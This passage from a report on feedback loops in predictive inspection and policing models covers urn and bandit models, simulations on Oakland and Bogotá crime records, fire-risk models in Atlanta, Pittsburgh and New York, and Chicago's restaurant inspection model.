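If the rates differ at all, the share of visits to the district with the higher rate tends to 100%, even if inspectors find a violation on 10% of visits to the north and 11% of visits to the south. Ensign and colleagues call this a runaway loop, but the theorem concerns the long run, which can be very long. Leaving chance aside, the factor by which the red balls multiply is the factor for the black balls raised to the power λ(north)/λ(south). Starting from five balls of each colour, the south's share takes about 6,700 visits to reach 60%, and more than a hundred billion finds to reach 90%. If the rates are 10% and 20%, it reaches 90% after about 2,400 visits, little more than a year's work in the imagined city. Starting with ten times as many records makes reaching each share take ten times as long. So a runaway is a practical danger mainly where the districts differ substantially.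 In that case the south does deserve more visits than the north, but with two-thirds of the violations it should get two-thirds of the visits, not nine-tenths.

Complaints slow the loop because they arrive from both districts wherever the inspector goes. If complaints track the true rates of 10% and 20% and count as much as violations the inspector finds, the south's share settles at 73%. That is better than 100% but still above the correct 67%. The evidence on housing shows why complaints don't track the true rates in practice.

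### Correcting the count

The urn model fails because a district's finds depend on how often the inspector goes there as well as on how many violations it has. Ensign and colleagues change only the last step, so that after a find the inspector draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two drawn balls differ in colour.

An inspector with a 60% chance of going north keeps 40% of the northern finds and 60% of the southern ones. The chance of adding a red ball is then 0.6 × λ(north) × 0.4, and the chance of adding a black one is 0.4 × λ(south) × 0.6. Both contain the factor 0.6 × 0.4, so their ratio depends only on the true rates. Equal districts therefore drift back to equal shares, and districts at 10% and 11% settle at about 48% and 52%. Analysts can get the same effect without discarding records by dividing each find by the probability of the visit that produced it, which survey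 statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Where complaints also enter the record, Ensign and colleagues correct only the finds and count every complaint from both districts.

The correction needs a known probability of visiting each district, and it cannot help a district whose probability is zero. It also assumes inspectors find violations at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues say it might fail if recorded incidents are skewed by area. It is meant to send visits in proportion to violations, which may not be what a department wants if visits do more good in one district than in the other.

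### Models that predict rates

Most risk models for inspections estimate the chance that a visit will find a violation, using data that include the clean visits. If inspectors make 600 visits to the north and find 60 violations, and make 400 to the south and find 40, the estimate is 10% for both, so the extra northern visits don't raise the north's score. But the department still inspects only the buildings with the highest scores, so the rest produce no labels.

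Suppose that 20% of a city's laundries have a violation and 15% of its bakeries do. The department inspects ten laundries and, by bad luck, finds no violations, which has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%. The model then scores laundries near zero and bakeries at 15%. If there are enough bakeries to fill the schedule, no inspector goes back to a laundry, and no new record can raise the score. Finding a violation at one of the ten laundries would have the same effect, because the model would score laundries at 10%, still below bakeries. The chance of finding violations at no more than one of the ten is 38%.

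Overestimates of risk correct themselves. If the first ten visits to laundries had found five violations, inspectors would have kept visiting them, and the score would have fallen towards the true rate of 20%. The errors that last are therefore underestimates, which leave hazards in place.

Mathematicians study this as the *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines that pay out at unknown rates. A greedy gambler always chooses the machine that looks best so far. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, includes an exercise to prove that, after a fixed number of initial tries, a greedy gambler may never return to the better machine. More initial tries make this less likely but don't rule it out. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that the probability of this failure remains substantial even with many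 initial tries.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when the greedy rule gets stuck. The cause is what they call a *decoy*, a false account of the world in which the option in use is the best one and yields exactly what it does in reality. In the example, the decoy is a city where the violation rate is 15% for bakeries and 5% for laundries. Inspectors who visit only bakeries will keep finding violations at 15%, which fits the decoy as well as the truth. For problems with finitely many possible accounts, the researchers prove that the greedy rule succeeds in the long run, whatever data it starts from, only if no decoy exists.

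A risk model has some protection against feedback loops because it scores buildings by characteristics that many of them share. Visits to old bakeries may show that old wiring is dangerous, which raises the scores of old laundries too. Slivkins and colleagues find that the greedy rule can succeed in such settings if the cases are varied enough and the outcome follows a formula with a few parameters. If analysts assume only that similar cases have similar outcomes, the greedy rule fails for almost every problem. Decision trees are therefore probably more vulnerable to feedback loops than a simple regression, because they rely heavily on past records of the same kind of building.

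A model that uses a formula for risk can still learn the wrong weights if the selected cases are too alike. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that investigates one claim at a time and updates its model after each. The chance of fraud depended on two characteristics, each between 0 and 1 and each with a true weight of 1. When the insurer always investigated the most suspicious claim, every claim it chose in 50 runs of 1,000 investigations had both characteristics at their maximum. The model could learn from these claims only that the weights add up to 2, and its estimates settled on wrong values for both. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5, for example, would fit these claims as well as the true weights. But they would put the chance of fraud at 82% for a claim with only the first characteristic and 62% for one with only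 the second, when both are 73%. Choosing claims at random, with suspicious ones more likely to be chosen, recovered the true weights.

Lock-in matters less to a department that only wants to find violations now. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that the greedy rule does well when there are many options and little time, because it abandons disappointing options and tries others. A department with a hundred kinds of business and a three-year programme may find plenty of violations this way, but it will still have a poor idea of how many it is missing.

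### When errors grow, freeze or fade

Whether an early error persists depends mostly on how inspection records enter the model and whether every kind of building still has some chance of being inspected.

| What the model uses | How the department chooses visits | What happens to an early error |
|---|---|---|
| Count of finds, equal true rates | In proportion to the count | Stays the same on average |
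| Count of finds, unequal true rates | In proportion to the count | Visits run away to the worse district, fast only if the gap is wide |
| Finds divided by the chance of a visit | In proportion to the corrected count | Fades |
| Share of visits that find a violation | Highest scores only | Underestimates can freeze; overestimates fade |
| Share of visits that find a violation | Every kind of building keeps some chance | Fades |
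| Reports that arrive without a visit | Any | Fades if people report equally everywhere; otherwise a bias remains |

A frozen error is easy to mistake for success, because the model is performatively stable and its forecasts hold up wherever inspectors go.

Many departments train only on the last few years of records, which affects the two kinds of model differently. If the model uses counts, a district's count falls to zero once its last find drops out of the data, and nobody visits it again. If the model estimates rates, the ten unlucky visits to laundries also drop out eventually. The model then has to score laundries using data on other businesses, which may be enough to bring inspectors back.

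### Simulations on police records

The most widely discussed evidence on these loops comes from policing. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) took an algorithm that the software company PredPol had published for forecasting where crime would occur and tested it on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated drug use in each part of the city from a national health survey and a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the census.

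Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as elsewhere. Run for every day of 2011, the algorithm would have sent patrols mostly to places already over-represented in the police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

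That first result shows a model passing on an existing bias, with no feedback. Lum and Isaac then added feedback by assuming that extra patrols raise the number of crimes observed in a targeted place by 20%, and including those crimes in the next day's data. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted places widened over the year. This widening follows almost directly from the assumption, and the 20% was not measured, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but not its strength.

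Ensign and colleagues ran their urn model on the same Oakland data. The two areas with the most records started with 609 and 379 balls, and the estimated drug use implied that the first should get 56.7% of the patrols. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate a limited training period. Over 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days, patrols converged on the first area alone. By the paper's formula, the first area's share should settle at about 60% when crimes reported by residents count equally with those discovered by police. The correction brought the share back to the right figure. In 300 year-long runs of PredPol's algorithm, the uncorrected forecasts varied widely from run to run, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the right ratio.

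PredPol replied that it did not use drug offences or arrests. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, answered in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. It added that targeted patrols would make even representative data unrepresentative. That holds only if patrols add to the records, so the argument again depends on who reports crimes.

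Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, examined PredPol's case by simulating a system that used only victims' reports. They generated six years of synthetic crime data for Bogotá, Colombia, to match a survey of about 10,000 residents. The share of victims who had reported a crime to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the reported crimes. On each of 189 days, the model chose the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the highest forecasts. They repeated the whole simulation 50 times.

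In Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported crimes, the number of hot spots the model chose averaged 20.4% of the true number. In Kennedy, where 28% reported, it averaged 126.1%. The lowest-crime cell the model chose in Rafael Uribe Uribe, a low-reporting district, had on average 2.7 times as much crime as the lowest-crime cell it chose in Kennedy. A simple moving average of past crimes gave similar results, so the problem is not limited to one algorithm.

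The researchers then divided each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This made the number of hot spots in each district more accurate, but the adjusted forecasts often picked the wrong cells because reporting also varies by chance within each district. A department that corrects its complaint records with a citywide survey could have the same problem.

In this simulation, patrols have no effect on crime or on reporting, so there is no feedback loop. The error enters with the first reports and stays. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that a model that ignores deterrence could move patrols away from places where they were reducing crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which uses Baltimore crime records, also leaves out the effect of patrols on crime and applies one reporting rate to the whole city. It suggests that the bias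 could change direction over longer runs.

### From patrols to inspections

The loop should be stronger for inspectors than for police in one respect, because violation records come almost entirely from inspections, while most crime reports come from the public. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and officers on the scene report about 6%. Patrols may add very little to the data. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 patrols of hot spots led to four arrests. Violation records are therefore more like drug arrests, which Lum and Isaac studied, than burglary reports.

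Other differences from policing weaken the loop in building inspection. Inspectors record clean visits, so analysts can estimate a violation rate, whereas police records rarely show where an officer looked and found nothing. The law requires periodic inspections of many buildings, which supplies labels for low-scoring ones if the department keeps up. Inspectors applying a written code also have less discretion than officers on patrol, although inspectors still differ from one another. And inspectors can run out of violations as owners make repairs, while a patrol can find drug offences on the same corner every week. Patrols may also reduce the crime they look for, but the evidence is mixed. The Pittsburgh trial reported 34% less serious violent crime in temporary hot spots, while a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction.

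On balance, an inspection department is less likely to face the runaway feedback of the urn model than a risk estimate that stays too low because no one inspects the building. The exception is a model that uses the number of past citations but not the number of past visits, and so has the same flaw as the urn model.

No simulation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the full loop on fire, health or housing inspection records. Revelas and colleagues used artificial insurance claims, and they explain that a comparison on real data would need cases that investigators had chosen at random. *Take a Chance* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) came closer by replaying several years of customs records from three countries and retraining the model on the items it had selected for inspection. Selecting a mix of high-scoring and other items eventually worked better than selecting only the highest-scoring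 ones.

The United States Internal Revenue Service has random cases of the kind that Revelas and colleagues describe. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) explains that the agency trains its risk model on a random sample of audits and never retrains it on the audits that the model selects. The sample for 2013 had 14,505 audits and deliberately oversampled some kinds of return. The average correction to the tax owed was $3,618 per audited return, or $1,174 when weighted to represent all 140 million returns. The agency can weight the results this way because it knows how likely each return was to enter the sample.

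## Evidence from deployed fire-risk models

A fire department can avoid most of the missing-label problem by predicting fires instead of violations, as Atlanta, Pittsburgh and New York have all done. A feedback loop in these cities would come mainly from visits that prevent fires and so make dangerous buildings look safe, or from inspection records that the models use as inputs.

### Atlanta's Firebird

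Atlanta's fire inspectors used to get a monthly list of the properties the department had inspected in the same month of the previous year. New businesses joined the list mainly when an inspector noticed one while driving to another appointment. Even without a model, this created a feedback loop in which inspectors visited a property every year or were unlikely to visit it at all.

*Firebird* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared the fire department's inspection list with business licences, liquor licences, a state database of childcare centres and Google's map listings. The department was inspecting 2,573 commercial properties a year, and the researchers found 19,397 others of the same types. Only 186 of the city's 507 vehicle repair shops were on the list, although the fire code requires their inspection because they hold flammable materials. Some types, such as "miscellaneous business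 service", include many properties that need no inspection, so the researchers also drew up a shorter list of 6,096 from the 100 types that inspectors visited most.

Even the shorter list had far more properties than the department could add to its schedule, so the researchers built a model to rank them. They trained it on fires at 8,223 commercial properties for which they had building data. Its 58 inputs were mostly fixed characteristics such as floor area, number of units and appraised value. The time since the last inspection was one of the few that changed.

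The model was tested with a *backtest*, which checks forecasts against past events the model has not seen. The model learned from fires between July 2011 and March 2014, then predicted which properties would have one in the following year. At a threshold that flagged 20% of the properties without a fire, it flagged 71% of those with one.

About 6% of the properties had a fire during the period of nearly four years, or roughly 130 properties a year if few burned twice. At that rate, the model would have flagged about 1,700 properties, and about 90 of them would have had a fire, compared with about 27 in a random choice of 1,700. The model was much better than chance, but about 19 of every 20 properties it flagged would not have had a fire that year.

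A backtest cannot show a feedback loop caused by the model, because its data come from before anyone acted on the model's scores. The researchers repeated the test for three successive years, training each time on all the earlier fires. They measured the *AUC*, the chance that a property that burned scores higher than one that did not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For one type of model, the AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.80 and then 0.82 as the training period grew. Repeating this yearly test after launch would have been a natural first check for change.

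The old inspections had already affected the data, though. The researchers could match scores to 5,022 properties that the department either inspected or might need to:

| | Properties with a score | Medium or high risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the annual inspection list | 1,975 | 188 | 9.5% |
| Not on the list | 3,047 | 266 | 8.7% |

One interpretation is that the old list was hardly better than chance at including risky properties. Another is that it included many of the riskiest properties, and yearly visits had brought their risk down to about the average. The scores are consistent with both, because the model learned from fires that happened while the visits were under way. If the second interpretation is right, a department that moved inspectors from the old list to the new one would see more fires at the properties that lost their visits.

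Once the model was ready, the department gave its inspectors the 69 properties with high scores. Of these, 27 had current or expired permits and needed another inspection, 13 needed new permits, 15 had recently gone out of business, and 14 did not need a permit. The inspectors found 48 violations. Madaio and colleagues do not report how many violations inspectors find in the same number of ordinary visits, so this count cannot show that the scores led inspectors to worse buildings. In addition, the model predicts fires, not violations.

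### Pittsburgh's weekly retraining

Michael Madaio, who led the Atlanta research, later led a similar project at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The city's fire bureau began using the resulting model in February 2018, and the model scored 20,636 commercial properties. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Fire Risk Project Named MetroLab's Innovation of the Month*, it estimates how likely a property is to have a fire incident in a given year. Its inputs include past fires, property assessments and city inspectors' records of violations, so inspection history can influence the scores.

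Inspectors saw the scores, from 1 to 10, on an interactive map. They could filter it by neighbourhood or building type and stop at a high-risk property when they were already nearby, according to Route Fifty's *How AI helps predict fire risk* (2020). Madaio told Route Fifty that the team did not want to replace the inspectors' decisions. The scores therefore influenced visits without determining them, and the article does not give the number of high-scoring properties that inspectors visited. If they visited few, any feedback would be weak.

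*DC-Check* (2022), a checklist for documenting machine-learning systems, gives the fullest description of the retraining in its worked example of the Pittsburgh model. Every Saturday, a scheduled program collects the latest data, retrains the model and updates the map. *DC-Check* reports that the model has no monitoring, on the grounds that it retrains weekly. It also reports that no distribution shift is expected, because the location stays the same and the model always uses the latest data.

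That reasoning holds for outside changes, but not for changes that the inspections cause. The checklist's entries appear to come from the team's published research, so they may not reflect everything the city did.

The team also built a residential model that scores census blocks. According to *DC-Check*, its inputs include the total numbers of violations and inspections in each block. The inspection counts make it possible for the residential model to avoid the urn model's error.

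Published figures for the commercial model's accuracy differ so much that they seem to describe different systems.

| Published figure | What it measures | Events counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 57 (88%) | High-risk properties that had an incident | Fire incidents "of some type" | Within a year, or "the following months" |
| 14 of 45 (31%) | Incidents at medium- or high-risk properties | Building-related fire incidents | About six months after launch |
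| 57% | Fires that the model detected | Incidents that the bureau coded as fires | Any six-month window |

The 88% is the share of flagged properties that had an incident, as reported in a university news story, *CMU Model Is Nation's Best Fire Predictor* (Barsotti, 2018). The 31% is the share of incidents that happened at flagged properties, from an April 2020 project update in Carnegie Mellon University's *Fire Risk Analysis*. A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

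The types of event must differ too. The 14 building-related incidents in the later count can involve at most 14 high-risk properties, so at least 36 of Barsotti's 50 properties had some other kind of incident, or had theirs outside those six months. The broader definition makes a high figure much easier to reach. In WESA's local radio report *AI Helps City Protect Buildings At High Risk For Fire*, Pittsburgh's fire chief said the most worrying buildings tend to be high-rise apartment blocks with several dozen units each. A block that size may well have some minor incident in most years, however well its owner maintains it.

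Barsotti's story appeared in June 2018, about four months after launch, so the 57 properties cannot have been followed for a year after inspectors began using the scores. WESA gave the same two numbers but described the properties as marked in the past six months. The most likely explanation is that the count includes scores from before the launch, which would make it at least partly a backtest.

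The 57% figure may also come from a backtest. Govlaunch's *Pittsburgh, PA Fights Fires with Predictive Analysis* presents it as a result from after deployment, but StateScoop's *Pittsburgh's Metro21 partnership predicts fire risk with data analytics* traces it to a status update the university posted on January 3. If that was January 2018, the fire bureau had not yet started using the model.

The most useful figure is that 14 of the 45 incidents (31%) were in properties the model had rated medium or high risk, because it compares scores with later incidents. Route Fifty also reported this figure, but as a third of incidents in "high-risk" buildings, leaving out the medium category. The university compares the 31% with a "base rate" of 0.20%, which makes the model look about 150 times better than chance. But 0.20% is the share of properties that had an incident, roughly 45 out of the city's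 22,000 commercial properties. The 31% should be compared with the share of properties rated medium or high risk, which was about 6% in Atlanta. If that share was similar in Pittsburgh, a random choice of the same number of properties would have included about three of the 45 incidents, and the model did about five times better. With so few incidents, the true figure for the 31% could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 46%.

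On these numbers, feedback could take years to build up. Suppose that the medium- and high-risk properties would have 28 building fires a year without visits, twice the six-month count, and that visits halve this to 14. Suppose also that the model's six-year training period moves forward with the calendar. After one year of visits, the records cover five years with 28 fires and one with 14, an average of 25.7. The group's estimated risk has fallen by only 8%, about as much as a six-year average varies by chance. If the visits continue for six years, it falls by half. Retraining every week does not speed this up much, because the rate of change depends mainly on the length of the training period.

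### The building that did not burn

When an inspector visits a building with a high risk score and it does not burn, even a perfect record of fires cannot show whether the visit prevented a fire or the building would not have burned anyway.

Suppose that a model gives 1,000 buildings a risk of 6% each, and inspectors visit all of them. The model implies 60 fires in the next year, but only 30 happen. Perhaps the model doubled the true risk, and the visits achieved nothing. Perhaps the model was right, and the visits halved the risk. If p is the untreated risk and e is the share of fires that a visit prevents, the records show only the combination:

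observed fire rate = p × (1 − e)

A fire rate of 3% among visited buildings is consistent with a 3% risk without visits if the visits prevent no fires, a 6% risk if they prevent half, or a 12% risk if they prevent three-quarters. More years of the same records would make the 3% estimate more precise, but they would not separate the buildings' underlying risk from the effect of the visits.

A department can learn even less from individual buildings. A building with a 6% annual risk of fire has a 94% chance of getting through the year without one if it isn't inspected, and a 97% chance after an inspection that halves the risk, so a year without a fire is likely either way.

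Ordinary accuracy measures count every flagged building that did not burn as a false alarm, so a model's measured accuracy falls as inspections prevent more fires. A department that drops its model because flagged buildings have stopped burning may be reacting to the programme's success. Retraining automatically introduces a similar error, as in the example where a 6% risk settled at a score of 4.6%.

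Excusing every false alarm makes a fire-risk model impossible to test. Madaio and colleagues argue that Atlanta's false positives were useful because those properties resembled ones that had burned and might catch fire soon. That is reasonable for a single property, since a 6% risk does not mean that a fire is due this year. But if a fire at a flagged property confirms the score, and the absence of one counts as either a fire prevented or a fire still to come, then no outcome at a single property can count against the model. A group of buildings burning less often than their scores imply can count against it, but only if inspectors left those buildings alone.

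Pittsburgh's figure of 50 out of 57 is also weak evidence that the model improved safety. If inspectors visited those 57 buildings soon after the model flagged them, the visits did not prevent many incidents. If they did not visit, the figure may show that the model was accurate, but not that using it made anyone safer. Madaio told Barsotti that nobody may ever know for certain how many fires such models help prevent.

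The ambiguity also depends on what inspectors do at a flagged building. Pittsburgh's fire chief told WESA that the bureau checks sprinklers, alarms and standpipes, the pipes that supply water to firefighters' hoses on upper floors. It also teaches residents about fire safety. Apart from the teaching, these measures mostly limit the damage after a fire starts, so a visit could make a building much less deadly without changing the number of recorded fires. A repaired alarm might add to the records if it alerts the fire department to a small fire that residents would otherwise have put out themselves. If visits barely change the number of recorded fires, there would be little feedback on the scores, but the fire records would also miss most of the benefit.

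Comparing inspected and uninspected buildings with the same scores could resolve the ambiguity if the department chose at random which ones to inspect. A department would need about 750 buildings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly fire rate from 6% to 3%, but Atlanta had only 69 high-risk properties and Pittsburgh had 57.

### New York's Risk-Based Inspection System

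New York has used risk scores for longer than either city and has published less about them. The fire department launched its Risk-Based Inspection System in May 2013 to choose about 50,000 of the city's 300,000 buildings for inspection each year, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site. Government Technology, a trade magazine, describes an algorithm called FireCast as the system's centrepiece.

New York's system scores buildings and schedules their inspections automatically. Route Fifty's *How FDNY uses analytics to find potential fire traps* (2013) lists its criteria, which include height, age, construction material, occupancy, violation history and the date of the last inspection. The last two come from earlier visits and can push a score in opposite directions. Which effect is stronger depends on the model's weights, which outsiders do not know. Madaio and colleagues could not tell whether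 the New York approach would suit Atlanta, because the city had given so little technical detail. Govlaunch likewise complained that other governments could not learn from it.

Inspectors can visit only one building in six each year, so these weights matter a great deal. If the score rises steadily with time since the last inspection, every building is eventually inspected, but otherwise some may never be.

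Soon after the launch, the chief programmer in the city's data analytics office said the system's predictions were stable but needed more data and risk factors, according to ExecutiveGov. Stability over a few months is not evidence against a feedback loop, because the loop depends on fires and repairs that accumulate over years.

The city has since added a lot of data. Officials told a council hearing in February 2024, summarised in citymeetings.nyc's *How do the FDNY and HPD collaborate to prioritize building inspections* (2024), that the system predicts the likelihood of a major fire and the potential for serious injuries or deaths. It draws on about 5 million entries in 350 categories from the city's housing agency. Fire companies update their list of priority buildings every month, also taking account of complaints and other inspections.

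This link between departments creates a longer feedback loop. A tenant's complaint may bring a housing inspector, whose findings may raise the building's fire score and bring firefighters. Another building with the same hazards but no complaint may get neither visit. Even if the fire department had an unbiased record of every fire, the housing agency's selective records could still bias the model that uses them as inputs.

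The department could update its priority list monthly without retraining the model, by keeping the weights fixed and only adding new data. Fixed weights would stop prevented fires from lowering the model's estimate for a whole class of buildings, but new violations and inspection dates could still change the scores of individual buildings.

The clearest official account of how the department schedules inspections comes from an audit of a different system. In January 2025, the New York City Comptroller, in *Audit Report on the Development and Implementation of the New York City…* (2025), reviewed the software that the department has used since 2021 to record and schedule inspections. The audit found that:

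- 49,834 annual inspections were overdue in May 2024.
- Supervisors changed the proposed inspection lists by hand, using staff calendars kept in other programs and their own knowledge of the sites.
- If a supervisor took no action on a proposed inspection within 45 days, the software cancelled it and did not reschedule it.
- Each inspection unit decided for itself how much to use the automatic scheduling.

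Most of the overdue inspections appear to be assigned to specialist fire inspectors, while ordinary fire companies carry out the risk-based ones, so the backlog does not measure how well the risk model works. The hand-edited lists may still make New York's inspection data hard to correct, because the standard corrections for selective labels fail if part of the reason for a visit is in a supervisor's memory or an old calendar that analysts cannot find.

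### Predicting fires or failed inspections

*A Building Fire Risk Prediction Validation Project* (2018), by the Canadian insurance-industry group Fire Underwriters Survey, is one of two other studies of city properties that also trained their models on fires. It used records from Vancouver and neighbouring New Westminster. The model learned from fires in 2013 to 2016 and identified about 70% of those in 2017. That figure means little without the share of buildings the model flagged, since flagging 70% of buildings at random would also include about 70% of the fires.

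Dey and Fern (2024), in *Data-Driven Structural Fire Risk Prediction for City Properties*, trained a model on more than 72,000 properties in a South Dakota city. The model's ranking was significantly better than a random ranking. The test data contained 320 fires among 23,947 properties, according to a summary by Acharya (2024). Both studies are backtests, so they measure whether the scores were informative before anyone used them.

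A department might prefer to predict failed inspections because fires are too rare to give a model many examples to learn from, even in a large city. Only 1.3% of the South Dakota test properties had a fire. Violations are far more common. In Atlanta, inspectors recorded 48 violations at a list of 69 addresses, while all 8,223 modelled properties together had roughly 130 fires a year.

A failed inspection is also a less ambiguous label for inspected buildings, because the visit cannot have prevented the outcome it measured. A high-scoring building with no violations is therefore a false alarm, if the inspector looked carefully and the owner had not tidied up in advance. The drawback is that uninspected buildings have no label.

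Inputs taken from inspection history, such as past failures, cause more trouble in models trained on failed inspections than in models trained on fires. Fire records eventually provide evidence against an inflated score for a frequently inspected building, because the building burns less often than predicted. But each new inspection can find another minor violation, which keeps the score high in a model trained on failed inspections.

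The choice of label can also change which buildings rank highest. In Atlanta, the strongest predictors of fire were floor area, land area and number of units. Big buildings have more kitchens, wiring and people, whether or not the owner follows the code, so a model can predict fires accurately and still send inspectors to buildings with few violations to correct. Washington, D.C. tested this in a field trial described later, and the highest-risk buildings did not always have more violations, according to The Lab @ DC's *Can predictive models find apartments and businesses at risk of fires?*.

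### Drift after launch and current use

None of the three cities appears to have published a measurement of how its own model changed the data. Pittsburgh came closest, with the six-month count and a 2018 workshop paper listed by Carnegie Mellon University. *A Longitudinal Evaluation of a Deployed Fire Risk Model*, by team members Lee, Lin and Madaio, examined how stable the model's performance was over time. Even a careful study of performance is limited by the ambiguity over buildings that did not burn, because accuracy can fall when the model gets worse or when inspections get better. A period of less than a year would also be too short to show much of the gradual change calculated above.

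| System | Updates | Results after launch | Latest public sign of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta's Firebird | Department received the code and discussed monthly updates | 48 violations found from a list of 69 high-risk properties | 2016 |
| Pittsburgh's model | Weekly retraining | 14 of 45 building-related incidents at medium- or high-risk properties | April 2020 |
| New York's system | Monthly priority list; retraining schedule not public | Dates and locations of inspections | September 2025 |

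It is unclear whether the Atlanta and Pittsburgh models are still running in 2026. The Pittsburgh Office of City Controller's *Performance Audit, Department of Public Safety, Bureau of Fire* (2023) covered hiring, buildings, vehicles and firefighters' health, but not the model.

New York's programme is the most likely to still be running. The City of New York's *Risk Based Inspections (RBIS)*, a public dataset of the visits that fire companies make under the programme, was last modified in September 2025. It contains the date and location of each inspection, which researchers could match with fire records to see how often inspected buildings burn. But it doesn't include the risk scores, so they could not compare those buildings with uninspected ones that had the same scores. The programme's age is another obstacle. If New York refitted its model in 2026 on the last ten years of records, all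 of those records would date from after the system began choosing buildings.

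## Evidence from Chicago's restaurant inspection model

Chicago's restaurant model predicts whether an inspection will end in a citation for a critical violation, so every label depends on an inspector's visit and judgement, unlike the labels for a model trained on fires. The city's health department began using the model in 2015 to inspect riskier restaurants earlier. The city published the code and training data, which allowed two groups of outside researchers to audit the model.

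### A gain of seven days in a simulation

Chicago has more than 15,000 food establishments and about three dozen inspectors, according to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*. The city's analysts fitted a logistic regression to 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014. The model predicted whether an inspector would cite at least one of 14 critical violations, such as keeping food at an unsafe temperature. Inspectors cited at least one in 14.1% of the inspections. Ten of the model's 16 inputs describe the restaurant and its surroundings, including violations at the last visit, the time since that visit, alcohol and tobacco licences, the day's temperature, and nearby burglaries and sanitation complaints. The other six indicate which group of inspectors was involved.

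The analysts tested the model on September and October 2014. Inspectors visited 1,637 establishments in their usual order and found critical violations at 258. The analysts then scored the same establishments and reordered the visits on paper, with the highest scores first. In the reordered schedule, 178 of the 258 (69%) fell in the first half of the visits, compared with 141 (55%) in the actual schedule. Inspectors would have found each violation 7.4 days earlier on average. The standard deviation was 25 days, and the new schedule moved some restaurants with violations later.

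No inspector followed the model during this test, although some descriptions suggest otherwise. Tom Schenk, who led the project, describes the test on the page *Food Inspections* as a "citywide experiment" in which inspectors found critical violations 25% faster.

The simulation also assumes that a restaurant cited in late October would have had the same violation in early September. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic question this in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*. They examined 8,783 routine inspections at 51 restaurant chains and found that, within the same chain, two temperature-related violations were more common in warmer months.

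In July 2015, the City of Chicago's *Mayor Emanuel Announces New Innovative System to Prioritize Food Safety Health Inspections* confirmed that the department was using the model to decide the order of visits among its highest-risk establishments. Inspectors did not see the model's scores. The director of food protection drew up the schedules, weighing the scores against other knowledge and practical limits.

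### Strict and lenient inspectors

To hide the inspectors' identities, the city grouped them by how often they cited critical violations and named the six groups after Chicago's train lines. The table's rates for shared restaurants come from the second audit, *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, by Singh, Shah and colleagues. The last column shows how the model adjusts a restaurant's odds of a critical violation for each group.

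| Group | Training inspections | Hit rate | Hit rate at restaurants that another group also visited | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1,174 | 40.6% | 40.2% | 4.7 |
| Blue | 2,897 | 26.5% | 25.2% | 2.6 |
| Orange | 3,769 | 13.6% | 15.1% | 1.2 |
| Green | 4,595 | 9.5% | 9.2% | 0.8 |
| Yellow | 2,762 | 5.8% | 6.7% | 0.5 |
| Brown | 1,878 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 0.3 |

Suppose that a restaurant's other inputs give it a 14% chance of a violation, or odds of 0.16 (the chance that a violation occurs divided by the chance that it does not). If Purple inspectors visited it last, the model multiplies those odds by 4.7, and the chance rises to 44%. If Brown inspectors did, the chance falls to 4%. A critical violation at the last visit multiplies the odds by only about 1.4 or 1.5, depending on the audit, because the two audits swap the weights for past critical and past serious violations.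 A restaurant that a Purple inspector passed at its last inspection therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical one that an Orange inspector cited for both a critical and a serious violation.

The audits also differ on which inspectors the model uses as an input. Kannan and colleagues describe the input as the group that made the previous visit. Singh and colleagues describe it as the group that makes the visit being predicted, and the city's own list of predictors includes "inspector assigned". The difference matters little for restaurants where the same group returns each time, but elsewhere it determines whether a restaurant's score reflects its previous inspectors or its next ones.

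Purple inspectors might find more violations only because they inspect worse restaurants. Singh and colleagues tested this by looking at restaurants that more than one group had visited over the four years of data, which was most of them. For each pair of groups, they counted how often the first inspector found no critical violation and the next one did, and subtracted how often the opposite happened. Violations appeared far more often than they disappeared when a Purple inspector followed a Brown one, and mostly disappeared when a Brown inspector followed a Purple one. The same pattern held in order across all six groups, and each group's hit rate at shared restaurants was close to its overall rate.

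The differences in violations found must come mainly from the inspectors. Repairs could explain why violations disappear after a Purple inspector's visit, because the city requires restaurants to correct critical violations, but they can't explain why violations appear after a Brown inspector has found none.

The comparison doesn't show whether Purple inspectors cite trivial problems or Brown inspectors miss serious ones. Singh and colleagues point out that inspectors can also help an owner fix a problem during the visit instead of citing it, so a low hit rate doesn't prove carelessness. The label therefore reflects both the condition of the kitchen and the habits of the inspector.

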